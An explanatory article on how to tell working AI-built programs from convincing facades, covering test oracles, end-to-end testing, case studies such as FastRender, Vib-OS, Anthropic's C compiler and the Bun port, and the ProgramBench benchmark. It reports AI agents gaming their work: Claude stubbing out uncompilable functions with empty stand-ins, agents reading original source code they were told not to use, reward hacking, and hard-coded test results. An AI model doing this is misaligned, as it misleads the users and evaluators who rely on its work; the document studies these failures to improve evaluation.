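# Telling working software from convincing facades in AI-generated programs

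## What it means for generated software to work

An AI coding agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a command line and a file editor to write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. Agents now deliver whole programs, including web browsers, operating systems, databases and web apps. The *artifact* is the software an agent delivers, meaning the source code, the build files and the running program. Many people judge an artifact without using it. They see a screenshot, watch a one- or two-minute video or scroll through the code, and from that they infer what the program does and sometimes what AI can do.

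A *facade* is an artifact that shows signs of a feature, such as a button, a menu entry or a line in the README (the text file that introduces a project), with no behavior behind them. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *UI2App*, use the same word for generated web apps that look correct but are "behaviorally inert". *Functional depth* is how much of its apparent or required behavior an artifact really has, including when features are used together and when something unusual happens. Both are matters of degree, and neither term implies that anyone meant to deceive. Demos have long left things out for good reasons. Mastykarz notes in *Don't confuse a demo with a product* that a demo can use one hard-coded user and a handful of records if logins and large volumes of data aren't relevant to what it shows.

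### One Save button at four depths

Suppose someone asks an agent for a to-do app with a text box, a list and a "Save" button. The user types "Buy milk" and presses the button. Whether Save counts as working depends on how much of the program behind the button one checks.

At the surface, the app draws the button. That takes a line or two of code.

Next, the button responds to a click by adding "Buy milk" to the list on the screen, perhaps with a "Saved" message. The code can do this by changing the page and nothing else. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build apps from visual designs, distinguishes drawing a control from implementing its behavior, and tests each control to see whether anything happens.

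At a deeper level, the item survives a reload. The app must store it somewhere that outlasts the open page, such as a database on a server, and fetch it when the user comes back. One case in *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark of generated web pages, involves opening an editor, typing some text, attaching an image, refreshing the page, and opening the editor again. The page handled the typing but lost the draft at the refresh. A reload can also bring back the wrong data. In a case from *LiveUIBench* (2026), a user of a wetland-sensor app asked for medium priority, and the interface acknowledged an update and displayed "Normal", but the saved record held low priority both before and after a refresh. A tester therefore has to compare what comes back with what the user asked for.

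Last, the item survives two users editing it at once. Suppose Ana and Ben share the list and both have "Buy milk" open. Ana changes the text to "Buy oat milk" and saves. Ben, whose screen still shows the old text, then sets the due date to Friday and saves. If the app sends the whole item each time, Ben's save replaces "Buy oat milk" with "Buy milk", and neither of them sees an error.

Chen and colleagues grade web apps on a similar scale, which runs from changes in the interface, through changes in the data, to data that persists between pages. An app can earn the top grade and still lose its data on a reload, because it can carry data between pages in temporary memory. The scale has no grade that involves a second user.

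The usual kinds of public evidence reach down this ladder unevenly:

| | Screenshot | Short video | Code listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app draws the button | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The button responds | No | Yes, if someone clicks it on camera | Mostly: a reader can follow the click to the code it runs |
| The item survives a reload | No | Only if someone reloads on camera | In part: a reader can find the storage code but cannot see it succeed |
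| The item survives two users | No | Hardly: one good run proves little | In part: an expert may spot a missing safeguard |

Even a video of an app being reloaded can mislead, because an app that always opens with the same three sample tasks looks, for ten seconds, just like one that saves its data. The person filming also chooses which steps to show, and naturally chooses ones that work. Reading the code has a different weakness, because a program depends on things outside the lines being read. *VISTA* describes deliveries that had an empty directory where the database's setup script belonged, so the database never got its tables. Someone who read only the code behind the Save button could find nothing wrong with it.

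### Why looks were once fair evidence

For decades people judged software partly by its looks, and this worked fairly well because a person who had built a polished interface had usually built the rest. Polish took time and skill, and few people spent either on an interface with nothing behind it unless they were making a mock-up. Mastykarz adds that builders also learned from the work, because to make a convincing demo they had to make choices, connect the pieces and run into some of the real difficulties.

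Economists have a general account of this. A signal is informative when producing it takes knowledge and effort that some people have and others lack. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, apply the idea to job applications and startup pitches. In their model the quality of a pitch is

s = a + eₙ + G·e_g + ε

where a is the sender's effort, eₙ the sender's expertise, e_g the boost that the sender gets from generative AI, and ε noise. G is 1 when AI is available and 0 when it is not. The evaluator sees only s and wants to know eₙ. The evaluator's average squared error comes to (1 − ρ²)σₙ², where σₙ² is the variance of expertise among senders and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the pitch. What matters, then, is what AI does to that correlation. An equal boost for everyone would do no harm, because an evaluator who knew about it could subtract it.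 A boost that varies from sender to sender makes the pitch less informative, unless the boost goes along with expertise (or against it) so strongly that it becomes a clue in its own right.

The model is about people, so applying it to programs is an analogy, with hidden functionality corresponding to expertise and a polished screen to the pitch. An agent can make a to-do app that stores nothing look finished about as easily as one that stores everything, so easy polish helps the empty app most, and screenshots of the two look alike. This weakens the link between appearance and functionality but need not eliminate it. If agents that design better interfaces also tend to write better storage code, appearance still gives evaluators some information about whether the rest of the app works.

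The link between how a program looks and how well it works was never tight. Joel on Software's *The Iceberg Secret, Revealed* (2002) put the interface at about a tenth of the work in a typical program and the visible pixels at less than a hundredth, and warned that nonprogrammers who see a beautiful screen will think the program is almost done. Plain screens can mislead people too. At one demo of a nearly complete system, still in plain fonts and black and white, the clients spent the whole meeting complaining about its appearance. The essay recommended deliberately making unfinished parts look unfinished, for instance with scrawled icons, so that a program's appearance reflects how much of it works. An ordinary request for an app includes no such instruction to the agent.

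Programmers used to rely on subtler signs, and these have become easy to produce as well. A public project with a hundred commits (recorded steps of work), a good README and automated tests used to suggest that somebody had taken care over it. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, reports being able to produce all of that in half an hour, and being unable to tell by looking whether the result is as good as a carefully made project. Willison now gives more weight to whether somebody has used the program, say every day for two weeks. That makes sense for the to-do app, since two weeks of use will include many reloads and, if two people share the list, sooner or later a collision between their edits. Testing can deliberately create some of these situations in an afternoon.

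### Who knows the right answer

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides every test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and an *oracle*, which decides whether the output is correct. In the paper's example, a function that checks whether a year is a leap year returns "false" for 1900. To confirm that this is correct, the oracle needs a source for the rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400.

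It is easy to find out the correct outputs for leap years, but not for most programs. The difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge outputs is called the *oracle problem*. In the to-do app, the list should clearly contain "Buy milk" once after a save and a reload. The correct result is less clear when Ana and Ben make conflicting changes. The app could merge the two changes, refuse Ben's save with a warning, or let the later save win, and a reasonable designer might choose any of these. The choice belongs in the *specification*, the statement of what the software must do, which can be prose, tests or an existing program. The request "Make me a to-do app" doesn't specify which option to use.

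In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function that takes a sequence of things done to a program and things observed in response, and returns true or false. Because it is partial, it returns no verdict for some behavior, and a one-line request leaves Ana and Ben without a verdict in the same way. Judged against a ground truth that always gives the right answer, an oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. In general no oracle is both. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls the resulting errors misses and false alarms. A miss is when the tester believes a faulty program has passed, as happens when a facade gets through, and a false alarm is when the tester believes a good program has failed.

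An oracle sometimes misses a failure because it checks too little of what a program does. Kaner cites the tester Doug Hoffman's example of a program that adds 2 and 2 and gets 4, but takes ten hours. An oracle that compares only the number would accept this. A partial oracle can still be useful. For example, anyone can tell that 1.465732 times 2.74312 is not 7,000,000, even without knowing the exact product.

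Mughal and Bilal think the source of an oracle's knowledge limits how far to trust its verdict. The knowledge may come from a written specification or from a separate program that does the same job. If evaluators trust an existing program enough to let its behavior decide, that program is a *reference program*. The knowledge may also come from a person, whom Barr and colleagues describe as the final source when no automatic oracle is adequate, or from the code under test. Tests that record what a program currently does will detect a later change, but they accept any bug that was there from the start. This last source deserves suspicion when an agent writes its own tests. The check "after Save, the list has one item" can be identical whether the agent took it from the specification or ran its own app and wrote down what happened. Mughal and Bilal add that their ordering of these sources is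 conceptual and does not measure error rates, and that a bad specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested reference program.

### Unit tests and end-to-end tests

A *unit test* checks one small piece of a program by itself, often a single function. For the to-do app, it might call the function that saves an item and check that the function reports success. A real database would make the test slow, so programmers often replace it with a stand-in that gives prepared replies. Bender (2016), writing for Google's engineers in *Testing on the Toilet*, describes an end-to-end test as one that runs the whole system from one end to the other and treats everything in between as a black box. For the to-do app, this test opens the app in a browser, types "Buy milk", presses Save, reloads the page and reads the list.

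The larger test offers more *fidelity*, which Graves, in *Larger Testing*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, defines as how well a test reflects the real behavior of the system. Graves lists problems that unit tests tend to miss. The stand-in may not behave like the real database. The program may be fine but its configuration wrong. Trouble may appear only under heavy traffic, or only on inputs the test's author never imagined. The risk with stand-ins is greater when one agent writes the saving function, the stand-in database and the test, because a single misunderstanding about how databases behave can affect all three, and every test will pass.

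End-to-end tests are slower and harder to maintain than smaller tests, and they fail at random more often. Bender therefore advises engineers to write few of them and use them for what smaller tests cannot reliably evaluate, such as concurrency (several things happening at once, like Ana's and Ben's saves). Much of this burden falls on a team that has to keep the same tests running for years while the interface changes, so someone evaluating an artifact once bears less of it. Tests that work from outside also require no knowledge of a program's language or internal structure, so with some care an evaluator can use one set of tests to judge to-do apps from ten different agents.

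A strict *end-to-end behavioral test* checks only what a user could observe. This can still include stored data. Users cannot look into the database directly, but they can see its contents by reloading the page or opening a second browser window.

### Two questions about a passing test

If the to-do app passes all its tests, that does not show whether the tests would have failed on an app that did not work. A test that presses Save and waits for the word "Saved", for example, passes on both the full app and the facade. An evaluator has to find out by experiment, such as deleting the storage code and running the tests again. If they still pass, they do not test storage.

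Tests can also be empty for mundane reasons. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that AI wrote entirely, along with tools to check it. The program that ran the tests had no expected exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure) for one test case, so it silently skipped that test. *TinyMonOS* ranks a false pass as the most dangerous output an oracle can produce, because the agent trusts it. The agent then builds the next part on top of the code that falsely passed.

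The *pass rate* is the share of tests the artifact passes, and the *full-solve rate* is the share of tasks on which every test passes. *Held-out tests* are tests the evaluator keeps back for scoring, so the builder cannot fit the code to them.

Other measures help show how good the tests are. *Coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. The *mutation score* is the share of deliberately broken copies of the program that the tests detect.

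*Property-based tests* check that a general rule, such as "whatever the user saves is there after a reload", holds for many automatically generated inputs. *Differential tests* run two programs on the same input and compare their outputs. In *human review*, a person uses the program or reads its code, and may find failures that nobody thought to test for.

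## What checks of well-known demos found

Outsiders have examined several of the best-known AI-built programs. The results range from a desktop full of icons that did nothing to software that a popular tool now ships to its users. How much outsiders could check depended on what the makers had released. An outsider can compile and use a program that comes with source code and build instructions, but can test very little from a video alone.

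### FastRender, Cursor's browser

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, announced that its agents had been building a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported that the agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin linked to the source code and showed some rendered pages in a video, but gave no build instructions and did not explicitly say that the browser worked. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that it "kind of works". His post drew over 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

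Two days after the announcement, a developer tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly, and noted that the project's automated checks were failing too. The post proposed that an announced browser should at least compile and display a trivial web page.

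FastRender met that minimum within days. Cursor added build instructions, and Willison (2026), in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them on a Mac and got a working window. Google's home page looked mostly correct, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark was repeated several times. Willison took these faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine, since a mature engine would have rendered the pages correctly.

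So the first check had shown that the program did not build, not that it was empty. The 100 commits that failed were also only about a third of one percent of the project's nearly 30,000. They may have covered only minutes of work, since Lin estimated in an interview for Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents were making thousands of commits an hour at the peak. Lin explained that requiring every commit to compile would have left agents waiting for one another, so the system allowed small errors that other agents soon fixed. This reasonably explains why a random snapshot would be broken, but not why Cursor announced the browser without marking a version that people could run.

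The interview also revealed that JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was switched off. The agents had disabled it while its engine was unfinished. GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN still loaded and were usable, if slow. The claim that the browser was built "from scratch" also needed qualifying, because the agents had copied in Taffy, an existing library that implements two of the main methods for laying out a page, and added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, as a stopgap. Lin had never told the agents which parts to write themselves, and said that a new version of the experiment was removing Taffy. Lin added that Cursor had built the browser to study how large groups of agents work together, not for real use.

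The agents' feedback may have influenced which parts they completed. Early in the project, they compared screenshots of their output with reference images. This method checks layout but barely tests interaction, and correct layout is roughly what Willison found.

### Two operating systems

Vib-OS is an operating system that its developer made by "vibe coding", or having an AI write the code while paying little attention to it. Its README lists a custom kernel (the core that manages memory and hardware), a macOS-style desktop, networking, and a full port of the game Doom. Tom's Hardware's *AI vibe-coded operating system is so bad it can't even run Doom* describes how a video reviewer called Tirimid put version 2.2.1 through a regular nine-point check.

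After several hours, Tirimid got the system to start. The desktop had a file manager, a terminal, a bar of apps and some status icons, and it would pass for a finished system in a screenshot. But the New Folder button and the Doom icon did nothing. The notepad didn't seem to load or save files. The calculator accepted typed numbers but didn't respond to clicks on its keys. The app labelled "Browser" was an image viewer, and the system could not connect to the internet.

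Vib-OS still scored five out of nine. One point was for the game Snake, which ran but had serious trouble redrawing the screen. The checklist overstated how fully the software worked because it gave a point to anything that started.

The developer replied that Tirimid had tested the version for x86-64 processors, which the README describes as buggy, and that Vib-OS runs best in an emulator on a Mac. That could well explain why it was hard to start. It explains the browser less convincingly, because a fault specific to one processor is unlikely to put an image viewer in place of a browser.

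Google's operating system is harder to judge, because Google published a description and a short video but no code. Google (2026) announced in May that agents running its Gemini 3.5 Flash model had built, from a single prompt and without human corrections, an operating system that could run FreeDoom, a free version of Doom. The job took 93 subagents and 15,314 calls to the model, and cost $916.92. Google called the result "barebones", listed missing parts such as floating-point arithmetic and sandboxing (isolating programs from one another), and acknowledged that students commonly build simple operating systems as coursework. *Gemini 3.5 Flash doesn't just write code, it builds entire operating systems* (2026), an article in The Next Web, described the same system as "Not a toy demo" but a full operating system.

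Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that nobody can evaluate Google's claim without the code, the prompt or the logs. Google did not define what counted as human intervention or report how many attempts came before the successful run. It also did not check whether the agents had copied existing code, though it raised that concern itself. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues also call "single prompt" misleading, because Google mentions prompts of many thousands of lines. In Google's post, that figure describes the instructions for organizing the team of agents, so the two statements would both be true if Google added a single request to those instructions. But somebody had to write the instructions, and the $916.92 covers only model usage.

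Google disclosed that an earlier run had finished suspiciously fast, and that its agents had been reading conversations from previous runs which the team had forgotten to delete. Google then added safeguards, including an "auditor" agent that looks for hard-coded test results and for what Google calls a "mock facade". Rabanser and colleagues credit Google for publishing the cost. They also count the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck, though this inference relies on Google's own account of the run.

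Some of Google's later results are easier to check. Google reports that a team of agents built a processor simulator whose timing differs from the real hardware by 0.71%, a result that can be checked against a physical chip. It also reports that the maintainers of widely used software libraries, who had their own reasons to reject bad code, accepted speed improvements from the agents.

### Anthropic's C compiler

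A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler, which was 100,000 lines of Rust, passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a notoriously difficult one from GCC, the standard free C compiler. It could also compile Doom, several large databases, and a version of the Linux kernel that started up on three kinds of processor.

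Anthropic released the code, and Carlini was unusually specific about the compiler's limits. It relied on GCC to compile a small piece of code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces into one program, were still buggy, so the demo video used GCC's. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Carlini also disclosed the human work, most of which went into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. When the agents got stuck on Linux, for instance, Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel and Claude's compiler the remaining files, so that a failure could be traced to those files.

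*CCC vs GCC* (2026) recounts that within hours of the compiler's release, someone reported that the first example in the README, a program that prints a greeting, would not compile on a fresh Linux installation. The compiler searched for two standard files in the wrong place. The fault is small, but it is the first thing a new user would encounter.

*CCC vs GCC* then tried to build the Linux kernel. The compiler compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. Carlini's demo had used GCC's assembler, and the outside build may have used the compiler's own, so both results could be right.

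The next test was SQLite, a small and widely used database. SQLite gave correct answers when built with Claude's compiler, but a benchmark took two hours and six minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds for an unoptimized GCC build. *CCC vs GCC* reports this as 737 times as long. A single query accounts for about 98% of the two hours, and without it the slowdown is around 10 to 15 times.

That query finds the values in one table that do not appear in another, and it ran about 158,000 times slower than in the GCC build. *CCC vs GCC* attributes this to inefficient machine code whose cost compounds over a billion steps. But a slowdown in each step doesn't compound. If every step takes ten times as long, a billion steps also take ten times as long. The GCC build also finished the query in 0.047 seconds, which is too short for a billion steps. It seems more likely that the two builds did very different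 amounts of work, perhaps because a compiler bug made SQLite use a slower method to get the same answer. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* tested another program, a simulator of a simple theoretical computer, and found correct output and speeds 12% better than unoptimized GCC. So the 737 figure describes one benchmark and should not be read as the compiler's general speed.

The most informative check came from Regehr (2026), whose research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs to expose faults in compilers. Someone had already reported that Claude's compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, which is a lot for a compiler that passes 99% of most test suites. Regehr used YARPGen to find more failures and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix them one at a time. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs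 from each tool turned up no further mistranslations.

Regehr considers the bugs basic, of the kind a person makes by not reading the rules of C carefully, and says that for people who work on production compilers the program "isn't even a useful prototype". But he also concludes that it was not fitted so closely to its original tests that a modest number of repairs couldn't make it handle other programs. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, also reviewed the code, and *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) describes him as generally impressed.

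### A database that reads every row

Another project had an AI rewrite SQLite in Rust. The result compiled and passed its tests. The essay *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* (2026) timed both versions on one of the simplest database operations, looking up rows by their primary key (the column that identifies each row), in a table of 100 rows. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and the rewrite took 1,815 milliseconds, about 20,000 times as long.

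The slowdown came from the rewrite's query planner, the part of a database that determines how to find the requested rows. SQLite stores each table as a B-tree, a branching structure sorted by an internal row number. When a programmer declares a column called "id" as an integer primary key, that column becomes another name for the row number. SQLite's planner can then use the tree to find a row by its id, and the number of steps grows like log *n* for a table of *n* rows. The rewrite also had a B-tree and working code to search it, but its planner used that code only when the row number appeared under a built-in name, such as "rowid", and not under a name the programmer had chosen. A request for the row where id is 5 therefore read the whole table, which takes *n* steps.

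Reading 100 rows takes far less than two seconds, so this is only part of the explanation. The rewrite also repeated slow work for each statement, such as reloading the description of the database's tables. Like Hoffman's ten-hour addition, the lookup passes any test that compares only answers.

### A small browser and a large port

The developer who could not get FastRender to build responded by making a browser with one agent. embedding-shape's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* lists the rules: three days of work, no outside Rust libraries, support for three operating systems, and the ability to display some websites. The resulting browser had about 20,000 lines of code, compared with more than a million in FastRender. It used the operating systems' own facilities for drawing text and images, which the rules allowed.

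Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, downloaded the ready-made one-megabyte program and opened the same blog that FastRender had nearly got right. Everything was in the right place, but one image was missing. One page is a limited test, but the claim was also small, and anyone could repeat the test in a minute. The claim was only that the browser handled HTML and CSS, the languages for a page's content and appearance, so the test did not need to cover JavaScript.

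The strongest case is Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the model use would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model Anthropic had not yet released.

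Claude produced facades here too. When Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, it replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner, who was watching the output, told the agents reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The stand-ins stopped appearing within a few hours.

Bun's existing tests are written in TypeScript and run on Bun itself, so they could test the Rust version without changes. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running, and reports that the port passed the whole suite on every platform with no test deleted or skipped.

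Even so, 19 known faults got through, all of which have since been fixed. In one, a line of code did necessary work inside an assertion (a check left in the code). Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust drops it from the version that goes to users, so the feature worked during development and broke in the release.

Use by other people gives some further assurance. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. Prisma, an outside database company, tested the port on failures it had run into before and reported that they were gone. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a thread on a forum for Zig programmers, one participant objects that the code is still essentially Zig written in Rust, so the $165,000 bought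 extra cleanup work for later. This objection is about how easy the code will be to maintain, not whether Bun works. Sumner agrees that the port closely imitates the Zig code and says this was deliberate.

An existing test suite clearly helped Bun, but it can't explain the whole difference. Claude's compiler also had good tests, and GCC as a reference for comparison, yet it still mistranslated random programs. Bun had the original source code to translate line by line, an engineer who knew that code well, and tests developed alongside a product in daily use. Bun is therefore good evidence about porting but weaker evidence about building a large program from scratch. No one has described the small browser as having any of these advantages. It had a narrow goal and a person steering the agent throughout, and its maker gave people something they could run.

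### Six ways a demo misleads

| Problem | Example | A check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead control | The New Folder button in Vib-OS | Press it and look for the folder |
| Missing subsystem | JavaScript in FastRender | Try a task that cannot succeed without it |
| Borrowed component | Taffy in FastRender | Read the list of outside libraries, and rebuild without the borrowed part |
| Features that do not combine | Kernel files that compile one by one but do not link | Feed the result of one feature into another |
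| Right but unusably slow | Key lookups in the SQLite rewrite | Time the program against a reference program, with small and large amounts of data |
| Undisclosed human help | An open question for Google's operating system | Ask for the prompts, the logs and the number of attempts |

Missing subsystems and borrowed components are misleading only when they contradict what the makers claimed. The small browser uses the Mac's own text drawing, which isn't misleading because its maker said so. Cursor's use of Taffy matters because Cursor had said its browser was built "from scratch". An evaluator should therefore write down the makers' claims before testing.

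Features that fail when used together are the easiest problem to hide in a video, since a presenter normally shows one feature at a time. Carlini found pairs of kernel files that worked separately but failed together. Shared documents carry the same risk. A sensible first test of the Google Docs clone that an agent built for $170 would be to have one person bold a paragraph while another types in it, and then have the first person press "undo".

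Human help is the only one of the six that testing the program cannot reveal. It does no harm to someone who only wants to use the program, but it matters when people treat the program as evidence of what AI can do alone. They then need a record of how the work was done. Sumner's account is useful because it includes the three hours spent planning the translation with Claude, the false starts and the days of watching the agents' output.

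## Testing a rebuilt program against the original

Anyone checking the Bun port could run the old version and see what it did. An evaluator can use such an original as the oracle for the rebuilt program. Two 2026 benchmarks, ProgramBench and MirrorCode, do this on a large scale. In both, AI agents must rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Results from the two that spring gave nearly opposite impressions of what agents could do.

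### Turning a program into tests

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) started with open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each project, they had an agent compile the original program, explore it and write tests. These end-to-end tests check the text a program prints, its exit code and the files it creates. One test for the database DuckDB imports a table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200, asks for everyone above 150, and checks that the answer includes Bob but not Alice.

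Some tests written this way are worthless, so Yang and colleagues filter them twice. They run each test on the original several times and discard it unless it passes every time, because even a perfect copy would fail a test that depends on, say, the current time. They also discard any test that passes on a dummy program that does nothing useful. A typical example requests the help text and checks only that the program exits without an error.

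Without the second filter, an evaluator can badly overstate how much of a program works. When the agent wrote tests without any quality checks, the dummy passed an average of 18.5% of them. An automatic checker that flagged weak tests for rewriting cut this to 3.7%, and Yang and colleagues then removed the remaining tests that the dummy passed. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, although their ranking stayed the same.

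The first filter can miss a test that fails only rarely. One published example, a test for the compression tool zstd, compresses random data, overwrites the middle byte of the compressed file with a fixed value, and checks that zstd detects the damage. But about once in 256 runs, that byte already has the fixed value, so the file is undamaged and a flawless program fails the test. A few repeat runs will seldom expose this. The flaw hardly affects an average score, but it could keep a perfect rebuild from getting a perfect score.

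The builder, another agent, then receives the compiled original and its documentation. It can run the original any number of times with any input, but it cannot read the file's contents or see the tests. It delivers source code and a script to compile it, and the evaluator runs the tests on the compiled program.

The tests only run the finished program, so the builder can choose the language and the internal design. Many earlier benchmarks gave agents a skeleton with named functions to fill in, so a sensible design with other names would fail. ProgramBench's agents used the original's language in only half of their runs. Lieret (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the first model to solve one of the tasks completely, did so at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python.

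### Keeping the original out of the answer

A few lines of code that pass every request on to the original program would match it perfectly. To block this, Yang and colleagues delete all copies of the original before running the tests. A subtler shortcut is to find the original source code and submit that.

Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to look up the original program's code, to see how often they would do it anyway. Nine AI judges reviewed each agent's commands and, by majority vote, found cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. Most of the agents that cheated had obtained source code, some by installing the program with a download tool and reading the copy it left on disk.

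These rates are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models. In one case, an agent had read the code of outside libraries stored on its machine, which five judges considered cheating and four did not. Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not enforce the rule reliably, so they cut off the internet for the main experiment. This prevents the easiest way of cheating, but perhaps not all others. Snorkel AI (2026), a company that makes benchmarks, notes that the ProgramBench team has since described reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the score is meant to reward) even with the internet blocked.

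### The results of May 2026

ProgramBench contains 200 programs, from small utilities to the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which processes video and audio. They range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code. The benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran an average of about 80% of the original program's lines.

Yang and colleagues tested nine models, and none fully solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six of the tasks (3%). All the models did better on small utilities than on the large systems.

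A score of zero can mean that the agents are weak or that the tests are unfair. Yang and colleagues reviewed all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. In five programs, including a calculator and a molecular simulator, a good rebuild might round numbers differently from the original, but they found no test that depended on such a difference. Critics dispute the first finding, pointing to seqtk, a tool for handling DNA sequences, whose tests seem to use two commands that the documentation leaves out.

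A builder may also miss behavior that the tests check, even though it can run any command that a test runs. It has to guess which commands are worth trying, while the agent that wrote the tests could read the source code and aim at rare cases. Yang and colleagues argue that the tests hide nothing, because the builder can run the same commands, but they accept that some behavior is hard to discover and regard thorough exploration as part of what they are measuring.

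Testing against the original also treats its bugs as correct behavior, so a rebuild that fixes a bug will fail any test whose expected output includes that bug. The tests do not measure speed or memory use, so the slow SQLite rewrite could pass tests like these.

### Pass rate and full-solve rate

Suppose two agents each rebuild a command-line to-do program that has four features, and an evaluator runs 500 tests on each rebuild.

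| Feature | Tests | Rebuild A passes | Rebuild B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an item | 200 | 200 | 192 |
| List items | 180 | 180 | 173 |
| Edit an item | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Export the list | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 500 | 480 | 480 |

Both rebuilds pass 96% of the tests, but neither passes every test, so the full-solve rate is 0%. Rebuild A cannot export anything, while rebuild B does everything, with occasional mistakes. This difference appears in the rows of the table but not in the two summary figures, so an evaluator should report results by feature wherever the tests allow it.

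A pass rate also depends on how many tests each feature happens to have. With 200 export tests instead of 20, rebuild A would pass 480 of 680 tests, or 71%, with no change to the program. Rebuild B would stay at about 96% if it kept passing 95% of the export tests. Yang and colleagues warn against reading the pass rate as the percentage of a program that works, and use it only to compare models.

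Omissions like rebuild A's do happen. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5.5 rebuilt gomplate, a ProgramBench program that fills in text templates and offers a large library of functions in named groups. The agent displayed the full list of groups at its fourth step but never mentioned six of them again, including those for cloud services and version numbers. The finished program had 17 groups but lacked those six, which caused 126 tests to fail.

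The full-solve rate has the opposite weakness, because it treats a program with one tiny fault like a program that does nothing. A perfect score also gets harder to reach as the number of tests grows. If each of *n* tests had the same independent chance *p* of passing, the chance of passing them all would be *pⁿ*. For 770 tests, that is about 0.04% when *p* is 0.99 and about 46% when *p* is 0.999. The true chance is usually higher because real failures cluster, with one missing feature failing many tests at once. Even so, the full-solve rate can stay at zero for a long time while models improve, and then climb quickly.

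Depending on the measure, one could accurately describe the same set of rebuilt programs as mostly working or as almost all failures. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rebuilt 200 programs and passed an average of 59% of the tests for each. It passed at least half the tests on 69% of the programs, at least 90% on 5.5%, and at least 95% on 1.5%. It fully solved one program (0.5%).

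### Scores since May

No model had solved a ProgramBench task at launch, but GPT-5.5 solved one within a week. In October 2026, sites that copy the benchmark's leaderboard showed about 70% of tasks as "almost resolved", meaning the rebuilt program passed at least 95% of the tests. The figure in May was 3%.

Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, runs its own version of the benchmark and reports much lower scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives that model, released in September, a score of 7.00% with a margin of 1.81 points, which was third among 66 models. That margin is what one would expect from 14 successes on 200 tasks, each marked as solved or unsolved. Copies of the Vals leaderboard showed a score of 19% in November. These scores appear to count only programs that pass every test, so they do not contradict the 70%. A model could pass 95% of the tests on most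 programs but pass all of them on only one program in five.

A score listed under one model may also partly reflect another model's work. Some Claude models hand a request to another model when their safeguards stop them from answering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% rate of such handoffs for Claude Fable 5 on ProgramBench. The instructions to ProgramBench's agents describe the task as reverse engineering, which may have set off the safeguards against hacking. For the later Fable 5.1, Vals AI used two Claude Opus models as substitutes. On another Vals AI benchmark, the score fell from 22.9% to 10.7% when every task a substitute had helped with was counted as a failure.

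### MirrorCode

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, developed *MirrorCode* with METR, which evaluates AI models. *MirrorCode*'s 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression and cryptography. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program but cannot see its code or use the internet, and a task counts as solved only when every test passes. The printed output must match the original's exactly.

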